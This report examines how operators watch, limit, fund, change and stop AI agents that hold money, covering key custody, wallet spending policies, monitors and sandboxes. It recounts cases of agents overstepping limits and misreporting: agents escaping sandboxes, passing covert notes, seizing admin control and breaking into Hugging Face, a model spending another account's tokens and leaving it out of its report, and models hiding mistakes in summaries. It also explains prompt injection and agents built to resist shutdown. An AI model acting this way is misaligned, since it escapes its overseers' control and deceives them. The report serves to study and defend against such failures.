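# Operator control over AI agents that hold money and keep running

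## What does it mean for an operator to control an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that chooses and carries out actions over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, code editor, email account or payment card. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and keeps it running. Operator control is the operator's ability to monitor, limit, redirect and shut down the agent. Few people doubt that an operator can do this with a program that only answers questions. Doubt arises when an agent holds money and runs for weeks, because money buys the computing it needs, and because some of the systems on which agents now keep money and run code have no administrator.

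Existing agents differ widely in how much control people have over them. OpenAI's shopping agents can pay by card only after the user has reviewed the items and the total and approved the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan (Bakolia, *ChatGPT Wallet Lets OpenAI's Dots AI Agents Shop On Your Behalf*). The payments company Wirex (2026) has announced Navoka, an agent with its own bank account and card that pays without asking, within limits the customer has set. Agents on the platform Spore.fun, which issue tokens to raise money and launch further agents, are much more independent. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) reports that even the platform's developers cannot end a running agent or access its keys.

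### The parties and the technology

Several parties besides the operator are involved in running an agent. The developer writes the program around the model, which consists of instructions, tools and the loop that feeds each result back to the model. The model provider trains the model or serves it over the internet, usually for a fee per use. The user gives the agent work or buys what it produces. A custodian holds money or keys for the agent or its operator and can refuse to release them. The host, most often a cloud company, owns the machine the agent runs on. One firm can fill several of these roles. Wirex, for instance, built Navoka and supplies its account and card.

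Any of them can interrupt the agent without the operator's consent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until July 1. An operator whose agent depended on one of those models lost it overnight because of a dispute in which the operator had no part.

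A blockchain is a shared record of accounts and transactions that many independent computers keep and check, so that no single one can rewrite it. A private key is the secret number that signs an account's transactions, and whoever holds it controls the funds. On Ethereum, a large public blockchain, a single private key controls an ordinary account, as Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Web 4.0*. A wallet is software or a service that keeps private keys and signs payments with them. It stores the keys, while the assets stay on the blockchain's record, according to *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a bulletin from the SEC, the US securities regulator. People who write about agents often use the word more broadly. For example, *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce by agents, also counts accounts at a custodian and card credentials lent to an agent as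 wallets.

A smart contract is a program that is stored on a blockchain, runs by its own rules and can hold funds. Nobody, including its author, can change or stop it unless its code allows that. A stablecoin is a blockchain token meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. The issuer is usually a company, which can often freeze the tokens at a given address.

The last term, trusted execution environment (TEE) or enclave, refers to a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or change. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) identifies remote attestation as its defining capability. The processor produces a cryptographic proof that a particular program is running inside a genuine enclave, and anyone can check the proof remotely. A program in a TEE can therefore hold a private key that the machine's owner cannot copy, and outsiders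 can verify this.

### Five powers

This report divides control over an AI agent into five powers: to see what the agent does, to permit its actions, to fund it, to change it and to stop it. The division is not established in the literature, but it is useful because real deployments often give these powers to different parties.

Seeing means access to the agent's logs, messages and payments. Permitting means that a person or a rule outside the model decides whether a proposed action goes ahead. Xia and colleagues write permission as a function that takes the agent, the transaction and the current state of the blockchain, and returns "allow" or "deny". Because the state is an input, the result can change when a spending limit runs out or a temporary key expires. For payments, the natural place for this check is the wallet, which *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) identifies as the point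 where a model's probabilistic output becomes a definite authorisation. A bare private key allows no such check. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls it a poor fit for agents because possession of the key equals unilateral control, so an agent that has it can spend the whole balance in one transaction.

Funding an agent includes both paying for what it consumes and being able to take the money back. Changing an agent includes giving it new instructions, a different model, or more or fewer tools. Changing gets less attention than stopping, although most faults call for it. For example, an operator whose agent quotes the wrong price wants to correct the price and keep the agent running. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design about agents whose owners have died, describes what would happen if nobody could change an agent. The agent's wallet still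 makes payments and its program still runs, but nobody corrects its behaviour, and small departures from its original purpose compound.

An operator can stop an agent by killing its process or revoking the credentials it acts with. This may take several steps even in an ordinary deployment, because an agent can hand work to sub-agents that may each need stopping. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a chain of credentials, so that revoking one also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. This should work wherever a service checks credentials before it acts, but it would not stop a sub-agent with its own private key from making payments, because a blockchain accepts any correctly signed payment.

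The usefulness of a power over an agent depends on who holds it, how fast it works and whether the holder can use it alone. *Law at the Speed of AI* relays a claim by the chipmaker NVIDIA that its monitoring hardware can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its boundary. OpenAI was much slower in July 2026, when agents it was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Although OpenAI was the operator, its power to stop the agents was close to useless during those days because it had not yet identified them as the source.

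The standard example of a system that no single party could stop is The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. Hu and Fangting note that when its code went wrong in 2016, halting it took a contested "hard fork", a change to the whole network's rules that the people running the network had to adopt together. Intervention was therefore possible, but slow.

Perez distinguishes what it is technically possible to stop from who may lawfully order a stop, and the five powers concern only the technical question. Legal responsibility for what an agent does is a third question.

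### Acting alone and resisting a stop

An agent that works without supervision may still be one that someone can stop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines autonomy as how independently an agent acts without human intervention. A highly autonomous agent decides and executes on its own, while a less autonomous one pauses often for approval. This definition doesn't cover whether someone could shut the agent down. For that, Hu and Rong use the term sovereignty, defined as "the practical absence of unilateral override power over a system's continued existence", where override power is the ability to stop or change an agent.

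How autonomous an agent is and whether anyone can stop it vary independently. An agent on a rented cloud server may go a month without an instruction, but its operator or the cloud company can still end the process at any time. A smart contract that pays out a fixed sum every Friday has almost no autonomy, yet it may run for years with nobody able to stop it. A sovereign agent is one that no single party, including its deployer, can stop, though several parties acting together may still be able to.

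Hu and Rong add that an agent's sovereignty depends on its position in its infrastructure, not on its intelligence. The same code has little sovereignty on a central cloud and much more inside a TEE on a network of independent machines. The degree of sovereignty depends on how well each layer beneath the agent resists interference. One of their cases is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. It depended on an account on X, which the social network could have suspended at any time.

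Part of the confusion comes from two meanings of "autonomous", according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the research group Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3). AI researchers call a system autonomous if it acts on its own perception and learning instead of following fixed rules. People who work on blockchains call a smart contract autonomous because it withstands tampering, censorship and shutdown. The survey calls the first "intelligence autonomy" and the second "execution autonomy". It says modern agents already have substantial intelligence autonomy but not necessarily execution autonomy, since an administrator can shut down the servers.

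Execution autonomy is close to what Hu and Rong mean by sovereignty. The IC3 terms are clearer than Hu and Rong's when it comes to autonomy. Hu and Rong define autonomy as operating without continuous human direction. A rigid program fully meets that definition, yet they give one as their example of minimal autonomy. The example makes sense only if autonomy involves the agent's own judgement.

Allen and colleagues apply their distinction to a claim common among companies that build wallets for agents, that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, which they list as a misconception. A wallet gives an agent automation, the ability to pay without a person approving each payment, and a conventional bank with a programmable interface can provide that too. It doesn't make the agent more intelligent or harder to shut down. This seems right about wallets in general, but if only the agent can use the key,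 the operator can't control the money, even if the operator can still end the process.

### Four levels of independence

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into four levels by how far they can keep themselves going without people. Each level adds an ability to the one below.

| Level | What the agent gains | What ends its operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sponsored | Tools and long tasks, while a sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and money | Shutting down the process or revoking its credentials |
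| 2. Self-funding | Funds that it can spend itself, and income that covers its costs | Shutting down the machine it runs on, whatever its balance |
| 3. Persisting through copies | Renting new machines and moving its keys, policies and memory to them | Removing copies faster than it makes new ones |
| 4. Adapting | Testing and installing changes to its own strategy, tools and code | Qu and colleagues name nothing that would |

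The threshold for level 2 is a break-even condition over some period, such as a week:

expected revenue ≥ model use + outside tools + computing and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

The inequality concerns an average, so meeting it does not guarantee survival. An agent that earns a small surplus in a typical week can still run out of money after two bad ones, so Qu and colleagues have it keep reserves. Even a rich agent at this level depends on a particular host or on an account tied to somebody's identity. They call this dependence the choke point.

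At level 3 the agent becomes a line of copies, which persists on average if new copies start up faster than others shut them down. Suppose each copy independently reproduces at twice the rate at which hosts remove it. By the standard arithmetic of branching populations (which is not in the paper), a line that starts from one copy still dies out half the time, while a line that starts from ten dies out about once in a thousand times. The assumption of independence is doubtful, because copies that draw on one wallet can fail together. Qu and colleagues observe that a developer who shares a wallet with the copies can hinder them all by withdrawing the money. A model provider that closed the copies' shared account would have much the same effect.

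Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent, which would be level 4, exists yet. The ladder is useful for asking how an agent funds itself and survives the loss of a machine, but it is a poorer guide to who can access the agent's private key. A level 3 agent on ordinary cloud servers keeps its private key on many machines, and any of their owners could in principle read it from memory and take the funds. An agent in a single enclave ranks at level 2 at best, even though its own deployer cannot access its money.

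### An agent that sells translations

An AI agent might sell translations online. Customers upload a document and pay on its web page. The agent sends the text to a language model, checks the result, delivers it, and pays for the model and the server from its earnings. The same business can run under two quite different arrangements.

In the cloud version, a small translation firm is the operator. It rents a server from a cloud company, buys model use through its own account with a model provider, and keeps the agent's money in a custodial wallet, where a custodian holds the keys and pays out under rules the firm has set. Navoka is a commercial product of roughly this kind. Wirex says that the customer sets the permitted merchants, daily caps and countries, that the agent cannot change these rules, and that any payment outside them waits for approval.

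In the enclave version, the deployer puts the agent into a TEE, where it generates its own private key when it first starts. Customers pay in stablecoins to the key's address. The agent uses its own money to rent its machine and to buy model use from a seller such as Venice.ai, which *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) cites as a service that takes cryptocurrency and requires no account. The deployer keeps no password or copy of the key.

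Part of controlling an agent is being able to see what it is doing. The firm that runs the cloud version can read every document, instruction to the model and payment as it happens. The deployer of the enclave version can see only what the public can: the payments on the blockchain and the attestation, which proves what program is running. Neither shows what the agent is currently doing with a customer's contract, and knowing the code is not enough to predict what the model will produce next. The company that sells access to the model does receive the text, so the party with the best view of the work may be a supplier with no interest in supervising it.

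The firm can also change what the agent has permission to spend. It can tell the custodian to pay only the model provider and the cloud company, up to 50 dollars a day, and to hold any other payment for a human decision. It can tighten the rule the same morning that something looks wrong. The enclave version has only the limits that the deployer wrote into it before launch. These may be strict, and the sealed program will enforce them at every payment, but nobody can change a 50-dollar limit that turns out to be wrong unless the deployer built in a way to do so.

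The firm funds the cloud version and can empty its account, which the custodian can freeze. Customers fund the enclave version, and anyone else can send money to its address, but only the agent can take money out. Hu and Fangting conclude that such an agent never dies and only goes bankrupt, since a gift from a stranger decades later would revive it. This is too strong for an agent in a TEE, because money sent to an address does not start a machine, and somebody must have kept the agent's sealed data in the meantime. The company behind the stablecoin can also freeze the agent's balance without the key.

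Changing the cloud version is routine, since the firm can edit the instructions, swap the model and restart the agent within minutes. The deployer of the enclave version cannot edit the sealed program, but the agent's behaviour can still change because an outside supplier serves the model that does the translating and may replace it. That supplier therefore holds part of the power to change the agent, and may not even know that the agent exists.

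The last part of control is the ability to stop the agent. The firm can stop the cloud version in a few seconds without anyone's agreement, and the cloud company can also stop it alone. The model provider and the custodian can each cripple the agent by withdrawing their service. In the enclave version, the deployer has no process to kill and no credential to revoke. An agent called tee_hee_he has demonstrated part of this arrangement. According to *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), it had exclusive custody of its own account and wallet keys, which locked out even its developers during the run. The owner of the machine can still switch the machine off. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* describes a TEE as a way to harden a single host and proposes splitting the key among several machines as the next step.

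The enclave version is therefore not sovereign when it runs on one machine, because the host can still stop it immediately and without anyone's help, even though the deployer has given up the power to do so. If the host stops the agent and the sealed data is lost, the money stays at the agent's address, where no one can spend it.

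## How do operators watch, limit and stop the agents they run?

The firm that runs the cloud version of the translation agent can watch, limit and stop it, but these powers help only if the firm uses them in time. Suppose the agent is halfway through translating a customer's contract and proposes to upload the text to an outside proofreading website. In a well-run deployment, software first checks whether the agent has permission, and a restricted environment limits which websites it can reach. If uploads need human approval, a person decides. Software then logs the action, and a second program reviews the log. If the review finds a problem, the firm gets an alert and someone suspends the agent.

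Permissions, restrictions and approvals can prevent the upload. Logging, review and alerts come after it, and suspending the agent prevents only later actions. How much harm an agent does before anyone intervenes therefore depends largely on how long its actions go undiscovered. In the 2026 incidents that OpenAI has dated, discovery took between a day and three months. Those incidents involved research models, and in the largest incident the models ran with fewer safeguards than customers' agents have.

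### Permissions outside the model

The simplest way to prevent the upload is to instruct the agent never to send customers' documents elsewhere, which would probably work most of the time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several American universities and other organisations, explains why an operator shouldn't rely on this. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text, and can't reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore hide an order in a customer's document, and the model may follow it. This attack is called prompt injection. Developers have trained models to resist it, but persistent attackers have kept getting through. Even without an attacker, a model can misread a vague instruction or behave differently from one run to the next.

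The paper recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The model can request any action, but a separate program, called a reference monitor, checks each request against a written policy and permits or rejects it before the action happens. The result is the same whether the request came from an attacker's trick, a mistake or a goal the model should not have. For this to work, every request must go through the monitor, the agent must be unable to alter the monitor or the policy, and the policy should grant only what the task needs.

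The translation firm could give its agent a short list of addresses it may contact. If the proofreading site is not on the list, the upload fails. The firm can explain the refusal by pointing to the rule, and it knows that deleting an address will never give the agent access to another. It has no such assurance when it rewords the model's instructions.

The check catches only what the policy forbids. If the firm had allowed the proofreading site because the agent uses it for public marketing texts, the confidential contract would go through as well. To prevent that, the monitor would need information showing that the text is confidential. Information-flow control provides this by labelling data and tracking where it goes. It works poorly with language models because a model mixes everything it reads. The only safe assumption at present is that the model's output carries the labels of all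 its inputs, so after the agent has read a few documents, everything it writes counts as confidential.

Writing the policy is also harder for an agent than for ordinary software. A phone app does one job, so its developer can set its permissions in advance, whereas an agent's task changes with every request and sometimes halfway through. Somebody has to turn "translate this and make it read well" into a list of permitted actions. A second language model could write the list, but nothing guarantees that the list would be right. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as an open research problem, which leaves a large gap in a proposal that depends on a good policy.

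The case for outside enforcement rests partly on the paper's analysis of eleven real attacks on commercial agents. In all eleven, information went somewhere it should not have. In one case, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required human approval for many of the commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one, which an attacker could use to extract secrets. If a monitor leaves even a few requests unchecked, the agent, or whoever is manipulating it, can use those.

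### The restricted environment

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits the files, programs and networks an agent can reach. The operator doesn't have to foresee each way the agent could do harm, as they would with a list of forbidden actions. For example, an agent with no internet connection cannot upload a contract to any website, whatever led it to try.

However, few useful agents can work in complete isolation. OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 gave agents no direct internet connection but included an internal service for installing software. The agents reached the internet through that service and then broke into Hugging Face. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the incident doesn't prove containment ineffective, despite the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will always find a weakness in whatever confines it. The paper's reason is that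 the environment broke the rule that every request must go through the monitor, because the service forwarded the agents' requests to the internet without any check.

This reply is right about what failed, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The guarantee holds only if the monitor and everything it depends on work correctly. The agents in July used previously unknown flaws in the software service, and more capable agents will presumably find more. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report is more cautious than the paper and recommends several independent controls for each purpose, on the assumption that any one of them may fail.

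### Human approval

An operator can have an agent wait for a person's decision before taking actions that are legitimate in some cases and harmful in others. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, illustrate this with an agent that drafts emails for a company. The operator sets what kind of decision is needed, when the agent should ask for it, whom it should ask and through which channel. In their example, once the agent has written a draft, it must get approval from the person who requested the email.

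The example is an illustration, not a test in a real deployment. In its sample log, a language model decided whether it was time to ask for approval. This is a weakness, because nobody would have received a request if the model had decided wrongly. The objection to letting a model write the security policy applies here too. A fixed rule, such as "ask before every upload", avoids the problem but produces more requests.

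The number of approval requests matters because people have to read them. A hypothetical agent that acts every twenty seconds takes 4,320 actions a day. If 2 per cent of those actions need approval and a person spends a minute on each, one agent requires nearly an hour and a half of review a day, and ten agents require more than fourteen hours. An operator in that position can hire more reviewers, ask for approval less often, or let reviewers approve requests faster than they can understand them.

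Tired reviewers are an obvious risk. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes human error among its basic principles because a user may misunderstand a permission prompt and allow something harmful. Human error played a part in two of the eleven attacks it discusses. The paper doesn't measure how quickly reviewers' attention declines as requests pile up.

Approval is also slow. If the translation agent asks at two in the morning, the customer may wait until nine, which gives the firm a reason to let the agent do more without asking. One compromise is the "auto-review" mode in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A second model reviews actions that need extra permissions and either blocks a risky one or asks the user. In what OpenAI calls preliminary experiments on records from the Hugging Face incident, this reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

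Even an attentive reviewer can approve a series of steps that each look harmless but together do harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in an internal model designed to work unattended for very long periods. In one case, the model worked around a security scanner to get at other systems' private solutions to a problem, and wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing so. A reviewer who sees one request at a time is unlikely to notice such a pattern, so an approval screen should show what the agent has already done as well as what it proposes to do next.

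### Logs, automated review and suspension

Without a log, an operator may never find out what an agent did, though logging does not itself prevent anything. Cheng and colleagues recommend recording, at a minimum, when the agent starts, pauses and finishes, what it does, which decisions it makes or refers to a person, and what that person answers. They also want a record of the agent's objectives and permissions at the start, so that an investigator can compare what it did with what it was supposed to do.

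The surrounding software should write these records, because an agent's account of its own work can be wrong. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists an incident that OpenAI discovered on July 9, 2026, in which several instances of a model in training added instructions to their summaries to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from the user. Even good records can be hard to interpret. According to *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), failures often arise from interactions between the model, its memory, outside services and the user interface, which makes them difficult to reproduce or trace to a cause.

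An agent can produce far more log entries than a person can read, so operators use other models to review them. OpenAI offers this kind of service to companies that build agents on its models. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the service checks a model's reasoning and actions for signs that it has misunderstood its instructions in a high-stakes situation, such as a transfer of sensitive data. The service can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and OpenAI tells customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

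What the service can do depends on how the customer's software connects to the model:

| Connection | Does OpenAI review it? | Can OpenAI stop the agent automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses interface, with a method that lets OpenAI recognise a continuing conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Responses interface, without such a method | Yes | No, but the customer can receive alerts |
| Chat Completions interface | No, though other safety checks apply | No |

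An operator could easily assume it has an automatic stop when it has only alerts, or no alerts either. The alerts give at most a category of concern, and sometimes no reason at all, for instance when the customer has arranged for OpenAI to keep none of its data. OpenAI warns that the alerts aren't a complete history, so the translation firm would need its own log to find out where each contract had gone.

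The review also runs while the agent works, without pausing it, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. Stopping the agent doesn't undo the action. If the firm's agent had uploaded the contract, the firm could have prevented a second upload and asked the proofreading site to delete the first, but it couldn't have reversed the disclosure.

OpenAI had a similar problem with its long-running model while the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted its results there. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but several participants had already seen it, and at least six later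 record submissions cited it.

After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging single actions. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of past cases where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity.

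That result is encouraging but not very informative, because OpenAI gives no catch rate and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. One of the misses rated as minor was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out before it ran, so the low rating seems partly due to luck.

### An unauthorised payment found after 91 days

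On June 26, 2026, OpenAI had an internal research model update a cryptocurrency trading app and get its code running on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. Running code there costs test tokens, which have little real value. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the prompt gave the model neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend tokens. After failing to get free tokens, the model checked 362 addresses whose recovery phrases, the sets of words that can unlock an account, were public. It found an account with enough tokens and paid the fees from it.

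The model's logs show that it considered whether it had permission. It decided the payment was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It then finished the task and left the payment out of its final report. OpenAI discovered the payment 91 days later, on September 25, during an audit of earlier runs.

The sum was trivial, but the case shows how an agent's spending can escape its operator's notice. A spending cap on OpenAI's own wallets would not have prevented the payment, because the model used somebody else's. Anyone who read only the final report would have seen a completed task, but the log recorded the payment and the model's reasons for making it. OpenAI apparently had this evidence from the start but took three months to look at it.

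OpenAI has since added protections to keep models off the internet during similar tests. It has also extended its monitoring to all model activity, and security staff are alerted immediately if a model goes online without permission. Either change would probably have prevented this payment or exposed it the same day, but they would help little with agents that are allowed online, as any agent that shops or pays bills must be. Operators have to review what those agents do online, which is much harder to automate than an alert that they have connected.

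### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In the two months before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's staff saw several signs of trouble. The agents worked on separate tasks and had no permission to communicate, but they began leaving one another notes in the internal software service.

| What the agents did | Who noticed first, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Began exchanging notes, May 12 | An internal OpenAI team, late May | About two weeks |
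| Took administrator control of the software service, June 26 | An OpenAI monitoring tool flagged related activity, June 27 | One day |
| Broke into Hugging Face, July 11 | Hugging Face, by July 16 | Five days at most |
| The same break-in | OpenAI, July 20 | Nine days |

Detection was quick in June, but the response was poor. Staff traced the June 27 alert to a cybersecurity test and saw that the agents were using the software service to pass messages, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the service failed under the load of the agents' activity. Responders found only then that the agents had taken control of it, so they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day the agents had reached the internet again.

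The team that noticed the notes in May also saw agents reach the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the notes or understand their significance. Six weeks before the break-in, OpenAI therefore had much of the information it needed, but the people who could act on it didn't have it.

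Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI tools with much of the detection and analysis of the break-in. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it hadn't run them on these tests. It didn't start investigating until July 19, when it got an alert about the agents' activity inside OpenAI. A day later, staff linked the agents to the break-in when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and they contacted Hugging Face.

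Stopping the agents took longer still. Early on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 parts of the software service that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported that all work with the model family was shut down by July 23, but it then found another version of the model, which it shut down on July 29. OpenAI had full legal and technical authority over its agents but needed nine days to stop them all, partly because it had to find out what was running.

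OpenAI has since changed its rules. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and testing where the models use tools and are at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, the on-call team let a suspicious run continue because it saw no need to stop it.

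This is the most useful of the changes, but an hour may still be too long, since the long-running model took only an hour to get out of its sandbox and post its results in public. OpenAI says it is working towards shutting down severe cases automatically. That would remove the delay, but it would also interrupt legitimate work whenever the monitor raised a false alarm.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But the company improved its monitors after the incident to recognise this kind of behaviour, so their success on the old records is weak evidence that they would catch something new. There is also no equally thorough outside account of OpenAI's response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked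 Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only July 7 to 13. Their review leaves out the warnings in May, the decision on June 27 and the shutdown.

### Incidents that outsiders found

In other cases, people outside the company were the first to report what OpenAI's agents had done. Grigera Naón mentions a September report by the nonprofit Transluce, which found that OpenAI agents had tried to hack public databases and an Australian government website while doing basic research tasks. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public collection of software packages.

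An operator may also know about an incident and not disclose it. CNA carries a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026 and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. In September it adopted a framework for publishing such cases, and by mid-October its public list had 19.

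The list cannot show how common these incidents are, and OpenAI says the same of its first six reports. The average incident also probably goes unnoticed for longer than the published cases suggest, because the incidents that stay hidden longest are the least likely to be listed.

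## Who holds an agent's money and keys?

An operator may take weeks to notice that an agent is misbehaving, but how the operator holds the agent's money can limit the loss in the meantime. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* notes that nobody can revoke a stolen private key. A finished blockchain payment is also generally irreversible, so the operator has to decide in advance who can sign payments and under what conditions.

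The key to an agent's money can be held in four main ways. A custodian can hold it, or the operator can hold it and give the agent a limited, expiring permission. Several parties can each hold part of the key, so that none can sign alone. The key can also be set up so that only the agent can use it.

### A custodian holds the key

In the first arrangement, the agent asks the custodian to make a payment, and the custodian signs it or refuses. The custodian can freeze the account at any time, and an operator who loses its password can regain access by proving its identity. But the operator depends on the custodian, which may refuse a legitimate payment, lose the money to hackers or go bankrupt.

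Product labels don't reliably show who is a custodian. Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, markets its Agentic Wallet as a self-custody wallet for AI agents, but says in *Introducing Agentic Wallets* that it keeps the private keys in its own infrastructure, out of the model's reach, and screens transactions. For its developer wallets, Coinbase promises in *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)* that even the company never sees the unencrypted key, because an enclave generates the key and signs with it.

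That protects against a dishonest employee, but Coinbase can still withhold a signature, since a company can decline to use a key that it can't read. Coinbase's *Server Wallets* lists blocking suspicious transactions as a feature. It also lists key export, which lets an operator take its key elsewhere. An exported key would keep working if Coinbase closed the account, but it could also be used to sign payments that Coinbase's limits would have stopped.

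### The operator lends a limited permission

The second arrangement separates savings from spending money. Fortune's *Crypto wallets keep getting robbed due to a basic design flaw* (2026) argues that most crypto wallets wrongly combine the two, so anyone who compromises the wallet gets everything. It proposes keeping the main funds in a "vault" and giving the wallet only the authority it needs for one session. That authority would be restricted by a spending limit, a list of allowed destinations and a time window, and would expire when the session ends.

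Ethereum already has much of the technology for this. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* points to the ERC-4337 standard, which separates the right to authorise a payment from ownership of the main key. A smart contract holds the money. The operator registers a temporary key for the agent, and the contract accepts payments signed with that key only if they meet the operator's conditions. The operator can cancel the temporary key without changing its own.

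Companies that sell agent wallets offer sessions too, but the sessions vary widely in length. AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* defines a payment session as covering a single interaction with an agent, with a set budget and lifetime. Agent sessions at Circle, which issues the dollar stablecoin USDC, last seven days.

A translation agent that runs for months would need a new session every week under Circle's rule. The expiry date ensures a weekly inspection if someone at the firm checks the accounts before each renewal, but it protects almost nothing if a script renews the session automatically. Similarly, a budget per session limits total spending only if something also limits the number of sessions.

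The operator can spend the main funds, revoke the agent's permission and restore its key from a backup. But if the operator loses both the key and the backup, no company can recover the key.

### Several parties share the key

The third arrangement splits the key into shares and requires a minimum number of them for each signature. Circle's *Agent Wallets* describes a "2-of-2" version, which has two shares and requires both. The technique, multi-party computation, produces the signature without anyone assembling the whole key. The agent never sees either share. Circle can't move the money without the user's authorisation, but it screens each transfer against sanctions lists and blocks those that involve sanctioned parties.

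Suppose there are *n* shares, each with a different holder, and *k* of them must sign a payment. A thief needs *k* shares to take the money, the owner can lose up to *n − k* and still reach it, and *n − k + 1* holders can together block a payment. In a 2-of-2 scheme, either holder can block every payment, and losing one share without a backup makes the money unreachable. In a 2-of-3 scheme, the owner can lose one share and still reach the money, but a single holder can no longer stop the other two from paying.

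Splitting the key protects against the theft of a share but does little to stop a bad order from the agent. If both shares sign automatically whenever the agent's request meets the rules, the agent can still pay a fraudulent invoice that meets them. An operator who wants a second check on large payments has to give one of the necessary shares to a person or to a separate program that evaluates them independently.

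### Only the agent can use the key

In the fourth arrangement, the agent runs inside a TEE that keeps the key from everyone else, as in the enclave version of the translation business. The agent accepts payment orders from outside only if the deployer programmed it to. Coinbase's developer wallets also keep keys in a TEE, but that enclave signs for whoever has the developer's credentials. The hardware may be identical in both cases, so you can't tell who controls the money just from knowing that a wallet uses a TEE.

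| Who holds the key | Who can spend | Who can freeze | Who can recover access | How the money can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian | The custodian, on instruction | The custodian | The operator, by proving its identity | Theft or bankruptcy at the custodian |
| Operator, with a limited permission for the agent | The operator, and the agent within its limits | The operator, by revoking the permission | The operator, from a backup | Loss or theft of the main key |
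| Several parties | Enough holders acting together | Enough holders refusing to sign | The remaining holders, if there are enough | Loss or theft of too many shares |
| The agent alone | The agent | Nobody, through the key | Nobody | Failure of the enclave and loss of its data |

In any of the four arrangements, an attacker may also trick the agent into paying, and a stablecoin's issuer may be able to freeze the tokens. The agent-only arrangement is the worst for an operator who expects to make mistakes, because nobody can correct them. Its security advantage over the others is that no employee, custodian or co-signer has a key to steal or misuse.

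### How a wallet applies a spending policy

A spending policy is a set of rules outside the model that the wallet applies before signing a payment. Suppose the translation agent wants to pay its model provider six dollars. It sends the wallet an unsigned proposal with the amount, the token and the payee's address. The wallet checks that six dollars is within the limit for a single payment, that the address is on the list of permitted payees, and that the payment wouldn't take the agent over its limit for the day, week or month. If the payment passes every check, the wallet signs it and sends it to the blockchain. Otherwise it rejects the payment.

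Coinbase's *Policy Engine* builds such a policy from rules. Each rule covers an operation, such as signing an Ethereum transaction, and accepts or rejects any transaction that meets all of the rule's criteria. A developer can attach one policy to a whole project and another to a single account. A firm with several agents could therefore set a common limit and still give the translation agent its own short list of payees.

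According to Circle's *Custom policies*, an owner who sets transfer limits must set one per payment, per day, per week and per month, and none may exceed the next. An owner who sets none gets a default limit of 100 USDC a month. This default is sensible because owners who never open the settings are probably also the least likely to notice a problem.

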